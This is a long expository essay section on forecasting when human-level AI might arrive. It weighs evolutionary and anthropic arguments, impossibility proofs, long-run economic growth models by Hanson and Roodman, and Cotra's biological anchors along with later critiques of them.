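*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, engineers might repeat evolution by breeding simulated creatures on computers. This would take so much calculation that another century of Moore's law (the steady doubling of computer power) would not be enough without enormous shortcuts. In the second, evolution's success might indicate that the problem is not very hard for anybody. This version doesn't require a giant computer, but it assumes that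 engineers can solve whatever problems evolution could, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

The argument from evolution assumes that evolution did not produce human-level intelligence by a fluke. Suppose that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved easily. Because of this observation selection effect, in which people can only observe a history that led to observers, the fact that humans evolved may not be evidence of how likely it was.

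How much it reveals depends on an unresolved dispute about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone finds herself in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the people who exist. She was certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that her existence is evidence that more people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she considers her room number. Her room number favors heads by the same factor, so she should think heads and tails equally likely.

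With SIA, the selection effect barely weakens the evolutionary argument, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more people like us. But SIA makes the argument too strong. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biologists found trillion-trillion-to-one evidence that intelligence evolved by a fluke, a believer in SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that they were wrong. With SSA, our existence isn't evidence either way about how easily intelligence evolves, so other evidence has to settle the question.

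Some of that evidence comes from other animals, because the selection effect guarantees only that every step towards humans happened once, among our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too. Evolution therefore seems to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without needing much luck. The evidence is weaker for the steps before and after that. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and no other living species has gone from a crow's abilities to a human's, although humans may have occupied the niche before anything else could. Octopus brains may also work in a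 way that could never scale up to human intelligence.

The timing of human evolution is also evidence that intelligence did not require hundreds of "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence required *n* such steps, the chance of completing all of them by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, with 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion years left. Of the planets where intelligence evolves before the habitable period ends, the share where it evolves this early is 0.8^*n*. For seven steps this is 21%, the figure that Hanson got. For 20 steps it is about 1%, and for 100 it is about two in ten billion.

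The evolution of human intelligence might still have needed a few hard steps, and their dates tell us almost nothing about how unlikely they were. Hanson compares them to locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only about the successes, a lock that takes 10 hours on average and one that takes a million years will both have taken around 15 or 20 minutes. The same model implies, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees six million years ago, but one could be enough to defeat the argument.

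The strength of the evolutionary argument depends on which steps in our evolution required luck. If the luck was in the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, since they already have electricity and computers. If it was in the final step from ape to human, they may need luck too. The evidence from octopuses and timing counts more against luck in the development of brains than against luck earlier on, which helps the case for AI. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support, which seems fair. That support is for the possibility of human-level AI. Brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nothing in the evolutionary record indicates how long a laboratory needs.

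### Arguments that it cannot be done

According to Chalmers, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that it may still be a mechanical system of some other kind, such as a network of simple connected units. Dreyfus's objection therefore applies to rule-based symbol manipulation, not to the method behind today's neural networks. Penrose thought that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, ordinary computers will never be enough, but people might build machines that exploit the same processes. John Searle and Ned Block questioned whether a perfect emulation would have a mind at all. That matters a great deal for ethics, but it doesn't affect whether HLMI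 is possible, because HLMI is defined by the tasks a machine can do. Human-level AI would be impossible only if a nonphysical mind affected the brain in ways nobody could copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for such a mind, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

A more recent challenge accepts that thinking is computation. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, agree that human-level AI is possible in principle, but say they have proved that building it by machine learning is infeasible in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D* of situations and the things people do in them. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that gives human-like responses slightly more often than chance:

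Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the behaviours that people might show in that situation. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*.

Ingenia has other advantages too. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, she needs only a modest chance of success, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that her task is still intractable, meaning that the resources it takes grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. (Like most such results, this assumes that a famous class of hard problems has no fast solution.) Their proof uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved intractable. The solver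 sees samples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and must decide which of two things is true: either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the samples and test the program it produced. If the program beat chance, a perfect one would have to exist. Since nobody can solve the puzzle quickly, she can't have a fast method.

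Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that systems that seem human-like are "decoys" that careful tests will expose. They conclude the same about individual abilities such as language and reasoning.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof changes the definition of *D*. Ingenia's task defines *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Her method would have to work on Hirahara's puzzle only if it worked on every such distribution, and her task requires it to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, records of human chess games consist almost entirely of legal moves. The proof establishes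 only that no fast method can learn every learnable-looking pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition. The proof still goes through, so it would imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it years ago. They succeeded partly because their design suits natural images, and a design that suits human behaviour might exist too. Arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict, may not repair the proof. People have poor working memories and do long calculations on paper, and if the data include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier.

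Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is achievable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. But his objection removes the support for their stronger conclusion. Even a sound proof would have trouble supporting their claim about "the next few decades", because an intractability result describes how the computation required grows as situations become more complex. It doesn't give the amount required at any particular level of complexity, including the human one. The proof would also apply only to learning from samples of behaviour, and a brain scan contains information that behaviour doesn't. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, while a true emulation would either have the memory or report that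 it didn't.

### Why possibility gives no date

These arguments should leave little weight on the view that human-level AI is impossible, which changes forecasts more over longer periods. Suppose someone uses Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, and Chalmers persuades them to lower their probability that human-level AI can never be built from 20% to 2%. Their probability that it arrives then rises by about half a percentage point for the next 10 years, 6 points for the next 200 and 13 for the next 1,000.

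The arguments also put an upper bound on the difficulty of building human-level AI, since it is only as hard as the easiest way of doing it. If scale separation holds, it is no harder than copying a brain, and if evolution wasn't a fluke, it is no harder than repeating the relevant part of evolution. Both are far beyond what anyone can do today, and an easier way may or may not exist. Turning the bound into a latest date also requires knowing how fast people's abilities are growing, which can't be inferred from the existence of brains or the fact that they evolved.

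Moravec's comparison with flight has the same limitation. In 1000 BC, birds were as good a proof that flight is possible as they were in 1900. Anyone who had concluded in 1000 BC that people would fly within centuries would have been right that human flight was possible but wrong about the date by more than two thousand years. Shulman explained in slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, that the date matters because AI in 2100 would bear on how the world should deal with climate change, whereas AI in 3000 would be mostly of theoretical interest. The brain and its evolution are compatible with either date.

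## What the long history of economic growth suggests

The record of economic growth might suggest a date for human-level AI, which brains and evolution do not. The world economy once took many centuries to double, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. If growth has sped up that much before, it could do so again, and machines that replace human workers are an obvious way that could happen. Robin Hanson and Open Philanthropy researcher David Roodman have each used thousands of years of data to estimate when that might happen.

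### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson divided economic history into stages in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, going back two million years. Because nobody kept records for most of that time, the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated world product by combining population estimates with a guess at income per person, based on how fast the population was growing. Hanson kept most of De Long's series but replaced its oldest figures, partly with a genetic estimate that about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago.

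Each stage, or growth mode, is an economy that doubles at regular intervals. A faster mode starts out tiny inside a slower one, hardly affects the total for a long time, and then takes over. If *x* is the size of the old economy and *y* the size of the new one, Hanson's preferred model combines them as

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

With *a* = 1 the two simply add up. The higher *a* is, the sharper the changeover. Hanson got 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, because the two activities competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, because those two helped each other.

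| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Doublings before the next mode overtook it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | unknown |

Hanson assumed that the next mode would differ from industry about as much as earlier modes had differed from the ones before them. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. A similar jump from industry's doubling time of 6.3 years would give an economy that doubles every week or two. If industry lasts for 7.6 doublings, as farming did, it will end about 48 years after 2020. If it lasts for 8.9, as hunting did, it will end about 56 years after 2020. Hanson gives the dates as 2067 and 2075. He also tried the growth of animal brains as a precedent, with about 16 doublings over 550 million years,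 and got 2120.

Other methods give very different dates. When Hanson counted how much the whole economy had grown under each mode, using hunting and farming as precedents gave 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote. A simpler model that adds four modes together gave 1963, 2032 and 2066, or 2162 with brains as the precedent. In another essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he put a fast-growth mode around 2150. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

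Hanson tested his method by using only the data up to 1900. The simpler model then predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, very close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold, because it put the industrial takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that dates are less reliable than growth rates. Growth since 2000 has fallen short of the preferred model too. When the old and new economies are the same size, the total grows at about half the industrial rate, so world product should have been doubling every 13 years or so around 2020, not every 19. (Hanson's data include an allowance for better goods, which explains part of the gap.)

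If Hanson is right, the next growth mode may already exist on a small scale. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took a century to double. By the late 20th century, the economy was doubling every 15 years too. Hanson pointed out that computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades. But he observed that fast-growing parts of the economy almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, so hardware may never become the next mode.

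### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

Roodman treated history as one long acceleration. He described his work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and gave the mathematics in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). In its simplest form, the size of the economy, *y*, changes according to

d*y*/d*t* = *s* · *y*^(1 + *B*)

The growth rate is therefore *s* · *y*^*B*. If *B* is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, the rate rises as the economy gets bigger, which people usually call hyperbolic growth.

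Suppose two economies start at size 1, growing at 1% a year. The first keeps growing at 1%. The second has *B* = 1, so its growth rate is 2% when it reaches size 2, 4% when it reaches size 4, and so on.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 87.5 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.7 | infinite |

The hyperbolic economy takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5. These intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a century. The same thing happens more slowly with a smaller *B*. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, which means each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

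The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues drew attention to this in 1960. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman used world product instead of population because he thought it better measured the capacity to innovate. His main series starts in 10,000 BC with four million people living on $400 a year each, a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at $74 trillion.

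A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added a random shock to growth at every instant, using mathematics related to the methods for pricing stock options. Each shock changes the size of the economy and so affects all its later growth. An early invention of the wheel, for example, could bring everything after it forward by a thousand years. In one of the first 20 histories that Roodman simulated from 10,000 BC, output became infinite by 3000 BC, while in others it was still finite in AD 5000. He then simulated 10,000 histories, and the actual record stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles.

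Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives only a 1 in 10^69 chance that output stays finite forever, although he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median year for output to become infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, assuming the equation is right.

Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation eventually stops working, because it leaves out things that matter more as growth speeds up. It assumes, for instance, that new technology spreads instantly, and it omits the economy's dependence on a limited flow of energy and on natural resources that can run out. When Roodman added such resources to a related model, output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the economy is unstable and could either explode or implode. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects some kind of explosion,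 most plausibly through AI.

### From more people to more machines

The case for AI rests on an explanation of why growth sped up. Ideas are unusual because people can share them without using them up. If a farmer copies her neighbour's plough, the neighbour still has his own, and both can grow more food. For most of history, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas led to more food.

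In Roodman's numerical example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice as many workers, tools and skills double output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input, taking it from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled each generation.

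The loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson uses this change to explain both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the past 150 years. A related post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, adds that when ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. On that view, it isn't surprising that growth hasn't sped up since 1880.

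Machines that could replace workers and researchers would restore the feedback loop, because a richer economy could build more of them. According to Davidson's report, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth (more than 30% a year) once capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in one parameter can overturn predictions of explosive growth. If machines do all the work, output depends on the amount of capital raised to some power α. Growth is explosive if α is above 1, but if α is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to ordinary rates.

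This objection is weaker if the economy also invests in research. Roodman assumes that the productivity of research spending varies as *A*^*φ*, where *A* is the level of technology and a negative *φ* means that each discovery makes the next one harder. In his example, a constant level of output is unstable if *φ* is above −9. American data since 1930 suggest a value of about −3, so ideas can get much harder to find without making the economy stable. His model assumes that the economy keeps investing fixed shares of its output however fast it grows. Its larger assumption is that machines can replace people in nearly every task, which a forecast of human-level AI has to establish.

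### Doubts about the ancient data

The long acceleration may not have happened as Roodman's curve describes. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found most of the evidence for growth before modern times extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, the population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in economist Michael Kremer's influential 1993 hyperbolic model came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. When Garfinkel fitted a curve to the population data up to 1700, he got a range for *B* of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data are compatible with plain exponential growth.

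The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel's post, showed how much the conclusion can depend on one population estimate. Suppose the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the 10,000 years before AD 1, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But suppose the estimate for AD 1 is too low and the population only doubled by 1500. The same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is quite plausible, and the evidence of acceleration disappears.

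Errors in the data matter less for Roodman's date. When he multiplied or divided his oldest figures by about 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But these tests assume the estimates are all wrong in the same direction, and they can't show whether a single hyperbolic curve is the right model.

Garfinkel leans towards a different account, in which the industrial revolution removed some barrier to growth. He argues that if a larger population were the main cause, it would be odd that the revolution began in Britain and not in China, which had about 30 times as many people. Before the revolution, people also got nearly all their energy from plants, which limited how much they could make or move until fossil fuels came into use.

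Archaeologists have found sudden changes in growth in individual regions. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) estimates that the population of northern South America grew by 0.8% a century for about 9,300 years, then by 11% a century from around 3,600 years ago. But the study fitted a model with one growth rate before a turning point and another after it, so it would have found two rates even if growth had sped up gradually. Christiano had made a similar complaint about Garfinkel's regional evidence, after finding that two exponential curves joined together often fit well even when the data come from a simulation of continuous, random acceleration.

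Christiano also argued that a series of separate modes needs more adjustable numbers than a single curve, and that growth has clearly sped up since 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. Even Roodman's tests favour a break of some kind. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and in similar tests output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. Output at every date he tested since 1990 was well below the middle of the predictions.

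### The slowdown and the next transition

The recent slowdown in growth is an argument against another jump, according to a passage quoted in a copy of the post *Hyperbolic growth*. The world economy has doubled three times since 1965, yet its growth rate has fallen from about 6% a year to 3.5%. The passage's writer thinks this is unprecedented and suggests that growth has already peaked. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he doesn't know whether this one will. Falling birth rates help explain the slowdown, and machines could remove that constraint.

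The slowdown is a bigger problem for Roodman's date. With data only up to 2000, his preferred method gave a median of 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved the median back 16 years, to 2047. His other samples of world product gave medians from 2041 to 2060, and population alone gave 2175. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found similar variation when extrapolating from different periods. The growth trend from AD 500 to 1000 would reach infinity around 2100, while the trend from 1300 to 1950 would have reached it in the late 20th century.

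Hanson's dates rest on even less evidence, since human history contains only two transitions between his modes. Someone using his table in 1700, with hunting as the only precedent, would have expected farming to last 8.9 doublings, until about AD 3200. By Hanson's reckoning it lasted 7.6, and industry overtook it in 2020. The forecast would have been wrong by only 1.3 doublings, but that amounts to about 1,200 years. At his industrial growth rate, the same error would be about eight years, so the forecast for the next transition could be much more accurate if the pattern holds a third time.

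Another transition remains plausible despite the doubts about the hyperbolic curve. Garfinkel thinks that someone who knows only that growth has jumped twice should give more than a 50% chance of at least one more jump, though he sets no deadline. A transition within the next century or two would therefore fit the historical pattern. Davidson's starting estimate already reflects some of this evidence, because he used the same two revolutions to set an upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI.

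Even a reliable date for the next growth mode would not establish when human-level AI will arrive. Neither Hanson's data nor Roodman's cover what machines can do. Hanson mentions mature nanotechnology as another possible source of very fast growth. AI that automated only research might also speed up growth while being unable to do many human jobs. And human-level AI could arrive without an immediate jump in growth if energy shortages, slow construction or laws held back its use.

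## Estimates from the brain and from evolution

Other forecasters have looked at computing power instead of economic growth and estimated when it will match a quantity found in biology. Hans Moravec estimated in 1988, from the workings of the retina, that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations a second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts both forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which argues against the whole method. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, also gave such forecasts very little weight, because estimates of the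 brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to thought that software would be the bottleneck.

### Cotra's anchors

Moravec compared computers with a brain that already works, but modern AI has to be trained first, and training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. Ajeya Cotra accounted for this in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies were running. Cotra had in mind a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, so it could arrive before HLMI.

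Cotra started from the speed of the brain, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated at between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a simple derivation of the middle figure. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, each handles about one spike a second, and a spike does roughly one FLOP, which makes 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra multiplied this by ten, to 10^16, because AI might use computation less efficiently than a brain does. A Japanese supercomputer could already run ten times as fast as that, but nobody could come close to training a model that large.

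Nobody knows how much computation the training would take, so Cotra considered several estimates, which she called anchors. The lowest is based on the time a person takes to become a mature adult, about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that comes to 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. By 2022 Google had used more than twice 10^24 FLOP to train PaLM, which was not transformative. Cotra thought a machine would need far more computation than a child does and put the middle of her range at about 10^28 FLOP.

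The highest anchor is the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with perhaps 10^20 alive at any moment. Cotra assumed that each performed 10^5 FLOP per second on average, a figure for nematode worms, because larger animals barely affect the total. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

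A third anchor treats the human genome as a very small model with about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Each trial takes a lot of computation, because a genome has to produce a brain that lives for years before anyone can tell how good the genome is. The total comes to about 10^33 FLOP. This is probably the strangest anchor. Alexander points out that most of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence and that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours.

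Most of Cotra's forecast rests on the remaining three anchors, which assume that developers train a brain-sized neural network much as they trained the networks of 2020. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 10^15 parameters, against 10^11 for GPT-3. From measurements of how much data networks of different sizes need, Cotra estimated that training it would take about

*H* × 10^30 FLOP

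where *H* is the "effective horizon length" in seconds. This is roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For playing a slot machine it might be one second, and for founding a company ten years. Even with *H* = 1, the model would go through 10^14 seconds of experience, which is about three million years, or 100,000 human childhoods.

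Cotra used three ranges for *H*: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. The midpoint of the second range on a log scale is about nine hours, or 3 × 10^4 seconds, so that anchor comes to 3 × 10^34 FLOP. She considered *H* the largest source of uncertainty in the report. Its value depends largely on whether long tasks break down into short ones. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a model that learns only to write a good next sentence. If it can write an essay by doing this repeatedly, it doesn't need training on millions of whole essays.

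The table lists the anchors with Epoch AI's figures for the middle of each range and the weights in Alexander's review.

| Anchor | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, days to years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
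| More than any of these | – | 10% |

### From computation to dates

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off once it had fallen about a millionfold. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

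At 2020 prices, a training run at the anchor of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would cost $300 quadrillion. If the price of computation and the amount that algorithms need both halve every two and a half years, the cost falls fourfold in that time. The table compares this cost with the most that anyone would spend, assuming an American economy of $20 trillion in 2020 that grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Cost of the training run | Most that anyone would spend |
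|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $1.2 quadrillion | $6 billion |
| 2040 | $4.6 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2045 | $290 billion | $420 billion |

On this anchor, someone could afford transformative AI by about 2045. Cotra repeated the calculation for a wide range of values around each anchor and combined the weighted results. She got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, and rounded the median to 2050.

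Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median estimate to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Much of the change came from lowering the bar to a model that could automate most AI research, since such a model could speed up work on everything else. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

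One discovery instead implied a later date. Cotra had assumed that the training data a model needs grows as *N*^0.8, where *N* is its number of parameters. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found, in work on a model called Chinchilla, that it should grow in proportion to *N*. Scaling up from GPT-3 to a brain-sized model multiplies *N* by 10,000, so the new rule requires about six times as much data as the old one. At the rates of progress Cotra expected, this would delay the date by only a year or two.

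### Why the method suits the next century

Cotra describes her forecast as probably too aggressive for the next few years and too conservative more than 50 years out. Over a few years, a shortage of training data or a new law could delay AI even if someone could pay for the computing. Over many decades, researchers will probably find ways to build AI that don't involve scaling up the methods of 2020.

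For the period in between, the anchors work better as limits than as estimates, as Karnofsky argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra modelled. But he expects the world to go, within the century, from having too little computing power to run a brain-sized model to having more than even quite pessimistic anchors require. If some other obstacle remains by then, researchers will have had decades and a strong incentive to remove it. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The last figure is far above Davidson's 20% for AGI by 2100, which was based mainly on the record of past research.

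On Cotra's assumptions, even someone who accepts only the evolution anchor should give about a 50% chance by 2100. This anchor is the closest her report comes to an upper limit on the computation needed, and the 50% estimate depends heavily on better algorithms. By 2100, with hardware a million times cheaper, 1% of American GDP would buy about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, which is 500,000 times less than the anchor requires. Algorithms would have to close that gap by needing less computation than evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom thought any attempt to repeat evolution would require an enormous shortcut of this kind. The anchor would not be an upper limit if evolution reached human intelligence by a fluke, since a second search of the same size might then find nothing.

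The method is of little use for forecasting dates after 2100, because if computing power is plentiful by then and human-level AI still doesn't exist, the obstacle must be something other than a lack of computing power.

### Do brains limit what engineers can build?

Yudkowsky thinks forecasts of human-level AI should not use biological quantities. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast when human-level AI will arrive by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy in completely different ways, and he expects them to use computation just as differently. He argues that the computation a mind requires depends on how much its builders know. A forecaster would therefore need a graph of that knowledge over time and another of the computing power required at each level of knowledge, and nobody has either graph.

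He also argued that Cotra's anchors would give too late a date. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain can perform only a short chain of steps each second, while a chip can perform billions. Evolution's designs are also wasteful. Most importantly, he expected someone to find a new approach before it became affordable to train a brain-sized network in the old way.

Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The moon travels through space, so the scientist works out when ships will be as big as the moon. He gets 2052, but space travel depends on inventing the rocket. Cotra answers that computation, unlike the length of a ship, can substitute for knowledge. With enough computation, a program could play perfect Go by checking every possible game, and a cleverer method does the same job with less.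 Her allowance for better algorithms is supposed to cover the discovery of such methods.

Yudkowsky replied that the allowance was far too small to describe the past. If the computing power required had halved every two or three years, researchers in 2006 could have matched any AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power. Computer chess gives some support to both sides. According to Paul Christiano, modern software would have let someone win the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computing power than the actual winner used, and modern hardware would have saved far more than that. But he added that faster machines alone could not have brought the old programs up to the standard of 2015. A steady rate of improvement may therefore be a good guide to how much computing power an existing ability will need, but a poor guide to when computers will gain a new one,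 such as human-level intelligence.

The anchors are easier to defend as upper bounds. Carl Shulman argued that researchers tend to find new approaches once they have enough computing power to experiment with. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, concluded from this that people with as much computation as biology used should do at least as well as biology, and should get there sooner if biology was inefficient. This doesn't follow if new approaches come much more slowly than the hardware, but it assumes much less than Cotra's median does.

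### What Cotra got wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened in the following years. Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, although she did not account for companies training their models for longer. Her large mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. They became about 200% more efficient each year, so the computation needed for a given result fell by two thirds annually.

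Altogether, effective compute (the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, the higher rate gives 140,000-fold growth, compared with 600-fold at the lower rate.

Cotra warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on the same OpenAI image-recognition study that Davidson used, which found that the computation needed for the task halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because she thought narrow tasks with clear scores were easier to improve on. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where most of the easy gains remain, than on easy ones.

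A rough calculation shows how much the forecast depends on this rate. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP, so the anchor of 3 × 10^34 requires about 3 × 10^11 times as much. Reaching it would take 21 years, until 2041, if computation grows 3.6-fold a year, and 11 years, until 2031, if it grows 10.7-fold. An error in the estimate of the brain's speed matters less. If the brain were ten times faster than Cotra thought, the model would need ten times as many parameters and, by her rule, about six times as much data, so training would take about 63 times as much computation. That would delay the date by about three years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster. Crox got a similar answer when he put the new figures into Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's to include AI that speeds up AI research. The model's median moved from 2043 to 2030.

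The anchors seem to matter less. Alexander thinks the shortest horizons are already ruled out, since models can do most tasks that take people seconds but have not become transformative. He also thinks few human projects need a horizon of years. But removing the extreme anchors and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's result.

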